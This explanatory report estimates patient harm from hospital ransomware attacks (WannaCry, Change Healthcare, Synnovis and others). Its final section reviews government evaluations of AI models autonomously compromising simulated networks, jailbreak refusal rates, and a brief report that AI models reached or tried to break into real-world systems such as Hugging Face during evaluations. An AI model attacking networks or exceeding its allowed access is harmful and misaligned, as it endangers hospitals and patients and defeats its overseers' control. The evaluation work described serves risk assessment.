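Even the extra deaths would have been too few to detect in overall mortality. At the survival rate of the other eight weeks, nine of the 22 patients would have lived instead of four. UC San Diego admitted 1,722 people from its emergency departments during the attack, so five more deaths would raise mortality among them by 0.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of both Medicare estimates. The Medicare figures are also an average over 74 attacks, many of them brief, whereas the Scripps attack disrupted a quarter of the region's hospital capacity for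 a month.

Both findings can be right, because an attack on a neighbouring hospital seems to add little risk for ordinary inpatients but may add a great deal for the few who need treatment within minutes. An estimate of deaths at neighbouring hospitals should apply the high added risk only to those few patients. Their number grows with the share of a region's beds that attackers disrupt and how long the disruption lasts.

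### Proving that an attack killed someone

Ransomware disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital in September 2020, apparently by mistake. The attackers had addressed their ransom note to the hospital's parent university. When police told them they had hit a hospital, they dropped the demand and handed over the key to unlock the data. According to International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, even with the key, the hospital needed nearly two weeks to recover its systems and could treat at most half its usual number of patients in the meantime.

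On the night of 11 September, an ambulance was taking a woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, to the hospital. The hospital could not take her, so the crew drove on to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away. Fortune (2020) reported that the detour delayed her treatment by an hour. She died soon afterwards, and news outlets around the world described her as the first person killed by ransomware.

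Prosecutors opened an inquiry into negligent homicide by the unknown hackers. They could easily show that the attack had delayed her care, but to treat the case as a homicide, they also had to show that she would probably have survived if the hospital had been working normally, as Data Center Dynamics explained. After two months they concluded that she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, corrected the story in the Fortune newsletter that had helped to spread it. The 2026 review by Straw and colleagues still mentions the news reports of a death caused by delay but leaves out the prosecutors' conclusion.

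In the other well-known case, a family sued Springhill, a hospital in Alabama, over their baby's death, which they linked to a ransomware attack there in 2019. Straw and colleagues describe it as the first lawsuit to connect a cyberattack with an infant's death. The case was settled without a court ruling on the cause, so the link between the attack and the death has been neither proven nor refuted.

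The family in that case sued the hospital for negligence, so they had to show that its care during the outage fell below a proper standard and that proper care would probably have saved the child. Proving that the computers were down would not be enough. A hospital can be at fault for poor care during an outage even if it was not to blame for the outage.

Legal tests like these will miss most of the deaths that statistics can detect. Patients in an attacked hospital on the day of the attack would ordinarily have had about a 6% risk of dying, and the attack added about 1.3 percentage points, so about 13 of every 73 deaths would not have happened without it. A prosecutor who examined the 73 deaths one at a time, knowing only that average, would have to conclude in every case that the patient would probably have died anyway, even though about 13 of them would have lived.

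Even the far more dramatic San Diego figures don't show that the attack probably caused any one patient's death. During the attack, 21 of 22 patients died or survived with serious brain damage, compared with about 13 at the usual rate. The attack would therefore account for about eight of the 21 bad outcomes, or 38%. An attack must more than double a patient's risk to be the probable cause of any one death, unless there is evidence about that particular patient, such as an alarm that nobody could hear or a test result that came too late.

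It is easier to show that an attack caused a death when the patient was expected to live. Doctors can rarely say that an elderly woman with an aortic emergency would have survived an earlier operation. A death in childbirth or from a wrong dose has fewer other possible explanations. Cases proven in court will therefore tend to involve patients who were healthy beforehand, even if most of the people who die in attacks are old and very ill.

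Hospitals also have reasons not to share the evidence. Michigan Public lists fear of liability, privacy law and damage to reputation. Straw and colleagues found posts by hospital staff who said fear for their jobs had discouraged them from reporting problems during an attack.

### What 316 reported harms can and cannot measure

Straw and colleagues worked around that silence in September 2026 by collecting what patients and staff had published themselves. Their 59 case studies yielded 132 distinct harms. They then searched 3,408 health-related forums on Reddit for mentions of known attacks and found 779 posts. A clinician on the team read each one, and 184 described harm to patients. The 132 harms and 184 posts make up the 316 entries in a public database called CIPHER (Cyberattack Impacts, Patient Harms & Emergency Response). Each entry describes the harm, quotes the source and names the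 medical specialty.

The review identifies two kinds of patient at particular risk. The first is patients with conditions in which minutes or hours decide the outcome, such as stroke, cardiac arrest, sepsis or major injury. The evidence about these patients comes mostly from published research, and the review gives Pham and colleagues' study as an example of the highest-quality quantitative work it covers. That rating concerns whether the methods suited the question, not the sample size, and 22 patients is a small number. Two of the review's six authors, Dameff and Tully, also worked on both San Diego studies, so its endorsement is not an independent check.

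The other patients at risk, such as people with diabetes or cancer, depend on digital systems to stay well and can deteriorate fast without them. An attack could disable a diabetic patient's glucose sensor at home, contributing to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and also take offline the hospital where they seek treatment, so that it has to send them elsewhere. At one cancer service, infusion visits fell by 63% just after an attack, and doctors rationed chemotherapy according to how soon a patient's organs were likely to fail and how much pain they were in. Studies of emergency departments would miss most of this harm, because the patients fall ill later and somewhere else.

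Counts of entries in the CIPHER database are not a sound basis for ranking the dangers. Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people harmed and the number exposed, and CIPHER has neither. One entry can describe one person's bad night or a delay in blood tests that affected a whole hospital. The researchers also entered some harms under several specialties, so the specialty totals overlap.

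The number of entries on an attack or specialty depends heavily on who writes about it. At least nine of the 59 studies concern the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, and four more are instalments of a series about one other attack. A well-documented attack therefore has more entries than a deadlier one that nobody wrote about. Published studies reported harm most often in emergency medicine, surgery and cancer care, while the Reddit posts were more often about psychiatry, neurology and obstetrics. Neurology has 30 posts, mostly from people with migraine or chronic pain who could not get their usual treatment. People who have just had a major stroke generally can't post, so their cases are less likely to appear.

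The posts are also unverified. The clinicians checked that each was relevant and not written by a bot, but they had no medical records to compare it with. One post alleges that a baby died after a monitor tracked the mother's heartbeat and staff mistook it for the child's. If true, hospitals should prepare for this kind of failure. Planners can learn from the post that the failure is possible and which equipment to check, but they can't use it to estimate how often the failure happens.

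The studies that can estimate rates started with everyone exposed. Dameff and colleagues counted all 7,039 visits during the attack, so they could calculate that 5.1% ended with the patient leaving without being seen. The Medicare study included every fee-for-service inpatient at an attacked hospital and estimated the toll at about one death a month, as Straw and colleagues note. No comparable estimate exists for patients whose cancer treatment stopped or for those who fell ill at home because they could not get their medicine.

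## WannaCry, Change Healthcare and Synnovis: attacks that reached many providers at once

When ransomware closes a hospital's emergency department, ambulances take its patients to nearby hospitals, which get crowded, as they did in San Diego, but keep working. This helps only while those hospitals have room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has ten hospitals, that each can take ten extra emergency patients a day, and that an attacked hospital has to turn 50 away. If attackers hit one hospital, the other nine have 90 spaces for 50 patients. If they hit two, 100 patients need the remaining 80 spaces, and 20 have nowhere to go. If they hit four, 200 patients need 60 spaces, and 140 have nowhere to go, seven times as many as with two.

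Separate attacks seldom overlap like this. The Medicare study covered 163 attacked hospitals over six years. Even if each had lost its systems for 15.8 days, the average disruption in the researchers' database, only about one hospital nationwide would have been down on a typical day. Hospitals in one region are much more likely to lose their systems at the same time if they share a dependency, such as an owner, a piece of software or a supplier.

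### WannaCry and a shared software flaw

On Friday 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Britain's National Health Service was not a specific target, but many NHS organisations were vulnerable because their Windows computers lacked current security updates, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts about the updates in March and April. It had also assessed cyber-security at 88 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other NHS services, and none had passed.

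WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts and locked devices at 34 of them, including 25 that ran acute hospitals. The other 46 reported disruption without an infection. Some had switched off email and other systems as a precaution because central advice did not reach them in time. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Many organisations could no longer email the national bodies meant to coordinate the response, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

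NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. At least 139 of the cancellations were for patients urgently referred for possible cancer. Of the 25 infected acute trusts, 20 kept treating emergency patients through the weekend, two of them with outside help. The other five diverted patients to other hospitals.

The damage could have been much worse. That evening, a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped WannaCry from locking any more devices. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east, and NHS England believes this is because WannaCry reached those regions earlier in the day. The attack also began on a Friday, just before most family practices closed for the weekend.

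Nobody recorded how many patients the five emergency departments sent elsewhere, or how many family doctors' appointments were lost. The Department of Health also does not know how many organisations lost access to records because they shared data or systems with an infected trust. That last number would be the most useful for judging how far an attack disrupts care beyond the organisations it infects.

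### Did WannaCry kill anyone?

Two studies have conflicting findings. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used national hospital records to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones before, during and after the week of the attack. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients. Emergency admissions fell by 4% and planned admissions by 9%. These trusts also had 6% fewer emergency department visits and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The study found no difference in deaths.

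However, they counted only deaths in emergency departments, and most people who die in hospital die on the wards. England had 310 emergency department deaths in the week of the attack, compared with between 303 and 360 in each of the four surrounding weeks. The average trust had 0.3 a day, and the estimated effect of WannaCry was zero, give or take 0.1. The data therefore only just allow for a rise of a third, which is roughly what the Medicare study found among inpatients. Diversion also biases the comparison towards finding no effect, because a patient diverted from an infected trust who died at an uninfected one counts as a death at the uninfected trust.

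*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2023) examined whether hospitals do better when they can see family doctors' records. Because WannaCry had disrupted some trusts in 2017, that year's regression adjusted for it, along with many other characteristics. One outcome was a mortality index that compares a trust's deaths over a year, in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, with the number expected for its patients. Trusts affected by WannaCry scored 7.282 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.429 to 11.135).

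This measure of death is better than the one in the 2019 study because it includes deaths on the wards and in the month after discharge. But the coefficient is so large that it is doubtful WannaCry caused it. If the index is on its common scale, where 100 means as many deaths as expected, these trusts had about 7% more deaths over the year. WannaCry disrupted the NHS for about a week. To add 7% to a year's deaths, that week would have needed nearly five times its normal number. Even the bottom of the confidence interval implies almost three times the normal number, which hospitals would surely have noticed. If the harm had lasted three months, deaths would still have had to average 29% above normal over that period.

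It is more likely that the affected trusts already had higher mortality. A trust that had not updated its computers may have been short of money or poorly managed in ways that also affected patients, and the infected trusts were concentrated in certain regions. The regression adjusts for staffing, bed occupancy and local deprivation, but it compares trusts within a single year, so it can't separate any effect of the attack from an earlier difference. The same trusts' scores for 2016 would be a simple way to check for one. Zhang and colleagues make no causal claim and say the association needs further investigation.

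Neither study rules out a modest rise in deaths on the wards that week. The first would have missed it, and the rise would be too small to see in the second's total for the year.

Ghafur and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if WannaCry had infected every trust. Emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients, and the value of lost activity would have been £35 million instead of £5.9 million. These estimates scale up the effect at the infected trusts linearly. In the week of the actual attack, about 3,800 people stayed away from infected emergency departments, and the rest of the system could absorb those who still needed care. If every trust had been infected, there would have been no uninfected trusts to take them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody understands what would happen then, so their figures are a reasonable guide to lost income but probably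 understate the added harm to patients.

### Change Healthcare and the payments that stopped

An attack can also disrupt many hospitals without reaching their own computers. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, checks whether insurance covers a treatment, processes prescriptions and passes claims from American hospitals and pharmacies to insurers for payment. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. On 21 February 2024, a Russian ransomware group called ALPHV BlackCat disabled much of Change Healthcare.

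The American Hospital Association surveyed all American hospitals in the third week of the Change Healthcare outage, and nearly 1,000 replied. *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024) found that 94% of respondents reported a financial impact and 74% a direct impact on patient care. Nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' approvals. Cash flow suffered at 82% of respondents, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. In addition, 67% said it was difficult or very difficult to switch to another company for the same services.

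Those percentages probably overstate the typical hospital's trouble, because hospitals in difficulty had more reason to reply, and the association represents hospitals and was pressing the government for support at the time. A second survey, of health technology executives, gives a better idea of severity. About 85% reported some effect on patient care, but the most common answer, from 40%, was "somewhat impacted", and only 20% chose one of the two most serious grades. *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports these results from testimony to Congress. The witness also described patients who could not fill prescriptions or had to pay the full price themselves, and chemotherapy patients looking for a way to pay for their drugs.

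Neither survey measured patients' health. A patient who can't afford a drug at full price may go without it and fall ill at home weeks later, and nothing in the hospital's records would connect that illness to an attack on a payments company. The study designs that found deaths in attacked hospitals would not work here, because they compare affected hospitals with unaffected ones, and the association believes the attack affected every hospital in the country directly or indirectly.

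The disruption also lasted longer for hospitals than for Change Healthcare. Of the hospitals surveyed, 60% expected to need two weeks to three months to return to normal after the company's systems were fully working again. In the meantime, many providers drew on reserves or took out private loans to pay staff and buy medicines. A hospital with little cash could have had to cut services even though its own computers were working.

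Attackers also obtained data on about 192.7 million people, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. That is more than four times the number exposed by all the ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations that Neprash and colleagues recorded from 2016 to 2021. The company's first official filing put the number at 500, the minimum for a listing on the government's public register, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. These figures don't measure how many people had worse care, and most of the 192.7 million probably had no treatment due during the outage.

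### Synnovis and the blood tests that hospitals could not get

Synnovis runs blood testing for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Two hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, own it jointly with the laboratory company SYNLAB, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*. Ransomware hit Synnovis on 3 June 2024 and sharply reduced the number of tests it could process. Almost every kind of hospital care uses blood tests, so losing them disrupted treatment more immediately than losing a payments system.

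By late September the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Family doctors in six boroughs had been unable to order blood tests. Most of the disruption came early. In the sixteenth week the trusts postponed only six appointments and five procedures, but the blood transfusion systems were still not fully restored.

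The transfusion problem spread beyond London because hospitals that didn't use Synnovis depended on the same stock of blood. Hospitals normally give patients blood that matches their own group, but if the laboratory can't confirm the match quickly, doctors can use group O blood, some of which is safe for almost anyone. Hospitals affected by the attack relied on this universal-donor blood, which strained national supplies, according to teiss' *Mid and South Essex NHS Trust impacted by 2024 ransomware attack*. Nearly four months after the attack, the NHS was still asking group O donors to book appointments urgently.

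London coped partly because other organisations helped. In an earlier bulletin, nearly three months after the attack, NHS England warned that planned operations and transplants would need "mutual aid" until transfusion services returned. Mutual aid is a form of diversion, in which other providers take on work that the attacked one can't do. Like other forms of diversion, it would have failed if the same attack had disabled the providers who were helping.

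### What the Synnovis harm counts measure

Health organisations rarely publish figures on the patients harmed by an attack. After the 2021 attack on Ireland's hospitals, health executives said they had no numbers on specific harms, as Claims Journal (2025) noted. Synnovis is an exception, because a year after the attack managers had identified nearly 600 incidents, of which 170 involved harm to patients. They graded one as severe, 14 as moderate and 155 as low, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack*. "Moderate" covers patients who needed further care but not immediate life-saving treatment, or who lost some independence for less than six months, according to the trade journal HSJ.

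The counts changed during the review. In November 2024 the local NHS reported five moderate cases, 114 low ones and no severe ones. By January 2025, data obtained by Bloomberg showed two severe cases and 11 moderate ones, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). HSJ could not tell whether the increase reflected new cases or a mistake in the first release. The total of 170 is firm enough to establish that the attack harmed many patients, but the number of severe cases is much less certain because it changed from zero to two and then to one.

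All these figures also depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. A clinician can easily report a lost sample, but a cancer found three months late because of a postponed appointment may never appear as an incident. The count is therefore likely to be too low, and it can't be compared with the Medicare study's estimate, which doesn't rely on incident reports.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. In a statement in Patient Safety Learning, the hospital said its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The one severe case in the harm count also led to an investigation at King's, so adding it to this death could count the same patient twice. Claims Journal (2025) described the death as the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack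 had caused or contributed to a patient's death.

King's said only that the delay was one of the factors, a weaker finding than prosecutors needed in Düsseldorf. Still, it is better evidence than a news report of a diverted ambulance, because clinicians reviewed the patient's care and identified the delayed test.

As with Change Healthcare, the data stolen from Synnovis reached much further than the disruption, so the Synnovis breach is a poor guide to where patients missed treatment. Cancelled appointments were confined to south-east London. But in November 2025 Synnovis told North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust, at the other end of England, that its patients' data had been stolen, according to the trust's *Details of the incident*. In June 2026 a Bedfordshire trust said that data on almost 33,000 of its patients had also been stolen, according to Digital Health's *Almost 33,000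 Bedfordshire patients had data stolen in cyber attack* (2026).

### Guadeloupe and suppliers as a way in

A supplier can also give attackers a way into the hospital itself. On the evening of 21 November 2026, an attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe knocked out telephones, imaging and software across its sites (RCI, 2026, *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une cyberattaque, une cellule de crise déclenchée*). The hospital suspected a weakness at a supplier (Loupia, 2026, *Une cyberattaque frappe le CHU de Guadeloupe en plein déménagement*). France's national cybersecurity agency said ransomware appeared to be involved. Its investigators were examining whether the attackers had come in through an unnamed technology supplier reportedly compromised several months earlier (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*).

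The hospital cancelled some operations, consultations and scans for most of a week. It suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns and called off Monday's chemotherapy sessions. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued, and the hospital asked residents to use its emergency departments only if they needed immediate help. It is the largest hospital on an island of about 380,000 people, and ambulances can't drive to one of similar size in the next city, so diversion could do less there than in San Diego. An attack on a single hospital can therefore disrupt care on an island as severely as several simultaneous attacks would in a large city.

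If investigators confirm that the attackers got in through the supplier, they will also need to know who else it served. A supplier with access to many hospitals' networks could give attackers a way into all of them, though nobody has reported that in this case. Two other French health organisations, Bordeaux University Hospital and the National Cancer Institute, disclosed attacks in the same week, but it is unclear whether the three incidents are connected. Bordeaux said its patients' care was not disrupted.

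Hospitals may not think of some of these companies as part of healthcare. Earlier that month, an incident at a maker of refrigeration equipment affected the systems that control cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026). A hospital can check its own defences and perhaps its laboratory's, but it is unlikely to check those of the blood service's refrigeration supplier.

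### How many patients does one attack expose?

These cases suggest that the average number of patients exposed per disruption, a term in the calculation of deaths per year, is too unstable for researchers to measure once and reuse. The attacks in the Medicare study hit about two hospitals each on average, while WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts. Adding one event of that size to a few years of data could change the average more than dozens of ordinary attacks would, so an average from years without such an event is a poor forecast for years that have one.

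The number of patients exposed is also of little use without knowing how their care was affected. The Change Healthcare attack affected far more people than the Synnovis attack, but mostly by delaying payments and approvals, while the Synnovis attack delayed tests that doctors use to decide on treatment. A small added risk can still matter when enough people face it. If an outage raised the risk of death by one in 100,000 for a million patients, it would kill ten people. The Medicare estimates imply less than half an extra death per attacked hospital among the patients they cover, so ten deaths would equal the toll among those patients at more than 20 attacked hospitals. No study could detect ten extra deaths among a million people, so the lack of a measured death toll for the Change Healthcare attack is weak evidence that it caused no deaths.

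The added risk per patient also depends on how many patients are exposed. When one hospital fails, its patients can usually go elsewhere, so the added risk stays fairly low, but it rises when many hospitals fail together because less help is available. Until now, simultaneous failures have mostly required a shared flaw or supplier, but an AI system that could run many attacks at once might cause them among hospitals with no such link. Multiplying the harm from a typical past attack by a larger number of attacks would then underestimate the total harm.

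## What the UK's simulated network attacks show about AI models

An AI system can run many attacks at once only if it can finish one without a person guiding it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this with the short security tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and with simulated networks called cyber ranges. Models improved so fast in 2026 that most of these tests became too easy for them. However, the ranges imitate companies rather than hospitals, and no security team was defending them, so a model that completes a range could not necessarily attack a hospital successfully.

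### How fast the time horizon has grown

Each of the short tasks requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It then runs a model on every task and uses the successes and failures to calculate the length of task, measured by how long an expert would need, that the model could complete 80% of the time.

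In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply a time horizon by 2.8, turning 16 minutes into 45, while the revised rate would multiply it by 5.9, turning 16 minutes into about an hour and a half. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

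The February estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and software engineering results from METR, a research non-profit, imply one of 4.2 months. The newest models' time horizons are much less certain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how far beyond them its limit lies.

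AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. Without a limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Criminals can use as many tokens as they think an attack is worth.

These results don't predict how many attacks hospitals will face. Doubling a model's time horizon may put many more networks within attackers' reach or no more at all, depending on what was stopping them before. The 80% standard is also stricter than criminals need, because a gang that fails at one organisation can try the next.

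### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, one of AISI's early ranges, has 32 steps, from first exploring a small, weakly defended company network to taking it over completely. AISI left a route for models to find and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to follow it.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which no publicly released model had done before. Across all ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps. Later that spring, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a harder range called Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

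Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in three and six of their ten attempts, but two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. As the AI Security Institute pointed out, the better results came from a later version of the same model, so a test result can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

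Success on a long range can also rise sharply when a model's skill improves only a little. Suppose a model has to get 32 steps right in a row and can't retry. If it gets each step right 93% of the time, it will finish about one attack in ten. At 99% per step, it will finish almost three in four. Real models do retry, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they help explain how models could go within months from almost never finishing a range to almost always finishing it. The same arithmetic can help defenders, because adding one obstacle that the model gets past only half the time would halve its success rate.

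On these ranges, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for the short tasks, and found that performance would probably still improve with more. The models start inside the network, as criminals do when they buy access from brokers. For a gang that buys access, The Last Ones covers most of the remaining technical work, but nobody is defending the simulated network.

### Zero Energy

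The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin reported that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed its design. The range follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI planted no route for models to find. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026.

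| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with AISI's five months of work, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the test that the model passed.

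Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still high. The runs show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy, but because they all used that one network, they are much weaker evidence of what share of other networks it could beat. To estimate that share, AISI would need many different ranges, and each one takes months to build.

The improvement between models may also have been smaller than it looks. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test two of the same models on challenges built from real systems, and found a large but less dramatic improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra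 therefore failed most of Irregular's challenges, although it solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models worked. Given only a goal, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. A hospital can stop attackers who rely on familiar weaknesses by fixing those weaknesses, but it is harder to defend against an attacker that can look for new ones. Until now, finding new weaknesses has required scarce and expensive people.

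The price will not deter many criminals. At the median price, a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000. That covers only the use of the model, and a gang would still have to get access, negotiate and launder the money.

### Test conditions that differ from a real attack

AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how much this matters. OpenAI asks its models for forbidden help with hacking, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

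A criminal can try again after a failed request. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten tries would succeed at least once 59% of the time. But a request that fails once will often fail again, repeated attempts may get the account banned, and a whole attack needs far more than one answer. The safeguards probably stop most casual users, but we can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether they would stop a patient and well-organised gang.

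Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. For a hospital with good monitoring, this is probably the most important difference from the test. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, which gives a team that is always on duty plenty of time to notice the intruder and cut it off. If nobody looks at the alerts overnight, an attack that starts at six in the evening could be over by half past nine the next morning.

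AISI had also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login credentials. The result is therefore weaker evidence of whether a model can break in from outside than of what it can do once inside the network. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a group of built-in Windows protections was off because it did not work well with the simulation software, and that the computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A well-run company would have had the protections on and the updates installed. The missing updates are a smaller objection when the target is a hospital, because many of the NHS computers that WannaCry hit in 2017 also lacked current updates.

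The models also had a narrow goal, which was to gain administrator control over one part of the network. They did not have to steal data, lock anything or interrupt anyone's work. Administrator control takes an attacker much of the way to a ransomware attack, but patients are harmed only if the attacker then disables something their care depends on and the hospital cannot quickly restore it.

The models also had no internet access and no human help when they got stuck, which held them back. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

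### From a simulated company to a hospital

The NCSC responded to the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes at length. The NCSC warned that AI progress had changed the risk calculation for all organisations, but cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some share of British organisations' networks, especially those that do not meet official standards such as Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic defences. It also expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

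Hospitals differ from Zero Energy in ways that mostly favour the attacker. AISI's range was small and had no old equipment, and no real users who might make mistakes. A hospital has thousands of users and many machines that stay in service for years. It often has to wait for the manufacturer to update a scanner or a laboratory analyser, and it may not be able to spare the machine during the update. The NCSC now asks organisations to update their internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and to replace or disconnect the ones they can't update. That is reasonable advice for an office, but a hospital may not be able to disconnect a scanner if it has only one.

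Cloud services could help hospitals or attackers. Zero Energy ran entirely on its own premises, which AISI calls unusual, since most organisations now rely on outside companies to run some of their systems and to check who is logging in. If another company hosts a hospital's health records, an intruder who controls the hospital's own computers may still be unable to lock the records, though staff could lose access to them. But an attacker who gets into the hosting company could reach many hospitals at once, as the Synnovis and Change Healthcare attacks showed for other kinds of supplier. AISI's results don't measure how well models would do against cloud systems.

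A large network could also be either easier or harder to attack. It offers more ways in, as Thesis9 notes, but takes longer to explore. A model with a budget of a few hundred dollars might run out of money before it reached anything important, or it might come across a forgotten computer in the first hour.

Monitoring probably matters more than any of these, and it varies a great deal. Some evidence from real systems of what happens when defenders are paying attention comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Hugging Face fended them off, but it took real effort and the help of open-weight models. Few hospitals could call on that kind of expertise. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic,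 OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by basic means.

These differences suggest that a poorly maintained hospital with nobody watching its network is more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy. A well-maintained hospital with a security team on duty is better protected than either range, and AISI has published no results showing how the Astra models would do against such a hospital.

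### When a person uses the model

The ranges measure what a model can do alone, not uplift, which is how much it could help a human attacker. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure uplift for the Astra models. Doing so would take a controlled trial in which researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and set both the same tasks on a simulated network. If, with invented numbers, 40% of the first group and 5% of the second succeeded, the uplift would be 35 percentage points. The trial would have to test novices and experts separately, because a model might help a novice succeed at a task they would otherwise fail, while only saving an expert some time.

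The range results put a lower limit on uplift for novices. Someone with no training would presumably have almost no chance against Zero Energy. With an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra and the software that AISI used to run it, the same person could enter the goal, wait, and do about as well as the model does by itself. They would first need to get such a copy and find a way into a network, and afterwards they would have to turn control of the network into money. Ransomware developers and access brokers already sell these parts of the business, so a novice with some money could buy much of what the model can't supply.

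Experienced criminals would mainly save labour. The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours, so one person could complete two such attacks in a 40-hour week. If a model does the work unattended, the same person could start dozens and check on them occasionally.

A model can therefore increase the number of attacks even if it is worse than a skilled human at each one. Suppose a gang has bought access to 100 networks but has only enough people to work on ten, and succeeds at half of those, making five attacks. A model that worked on all 100 and succeeded at one in five would produce 20. But if it was also easier to detect, and defenders stopped three quarters of those 20 before they did any harm, the total would be back to five. The number of successful attacks that AI adds depends as much on detection as on the success rates that AISI measures.

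In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale, but unlikely to change their goals. More attacks of the same kind would be enough to disrupt more hospitals, because gangs often hit them without setting out to.

### How far freely available models lag behind

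Switching off the safeguards made the Zero Energy test unrealistic for a model that only OpenAI controls. The same test would be much more realistic for an open-weight model, because attackers can remove its safeguards. The date an open-weight model reaches a given level of hacking ability may therefore matter more to hospitals than when a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic does.

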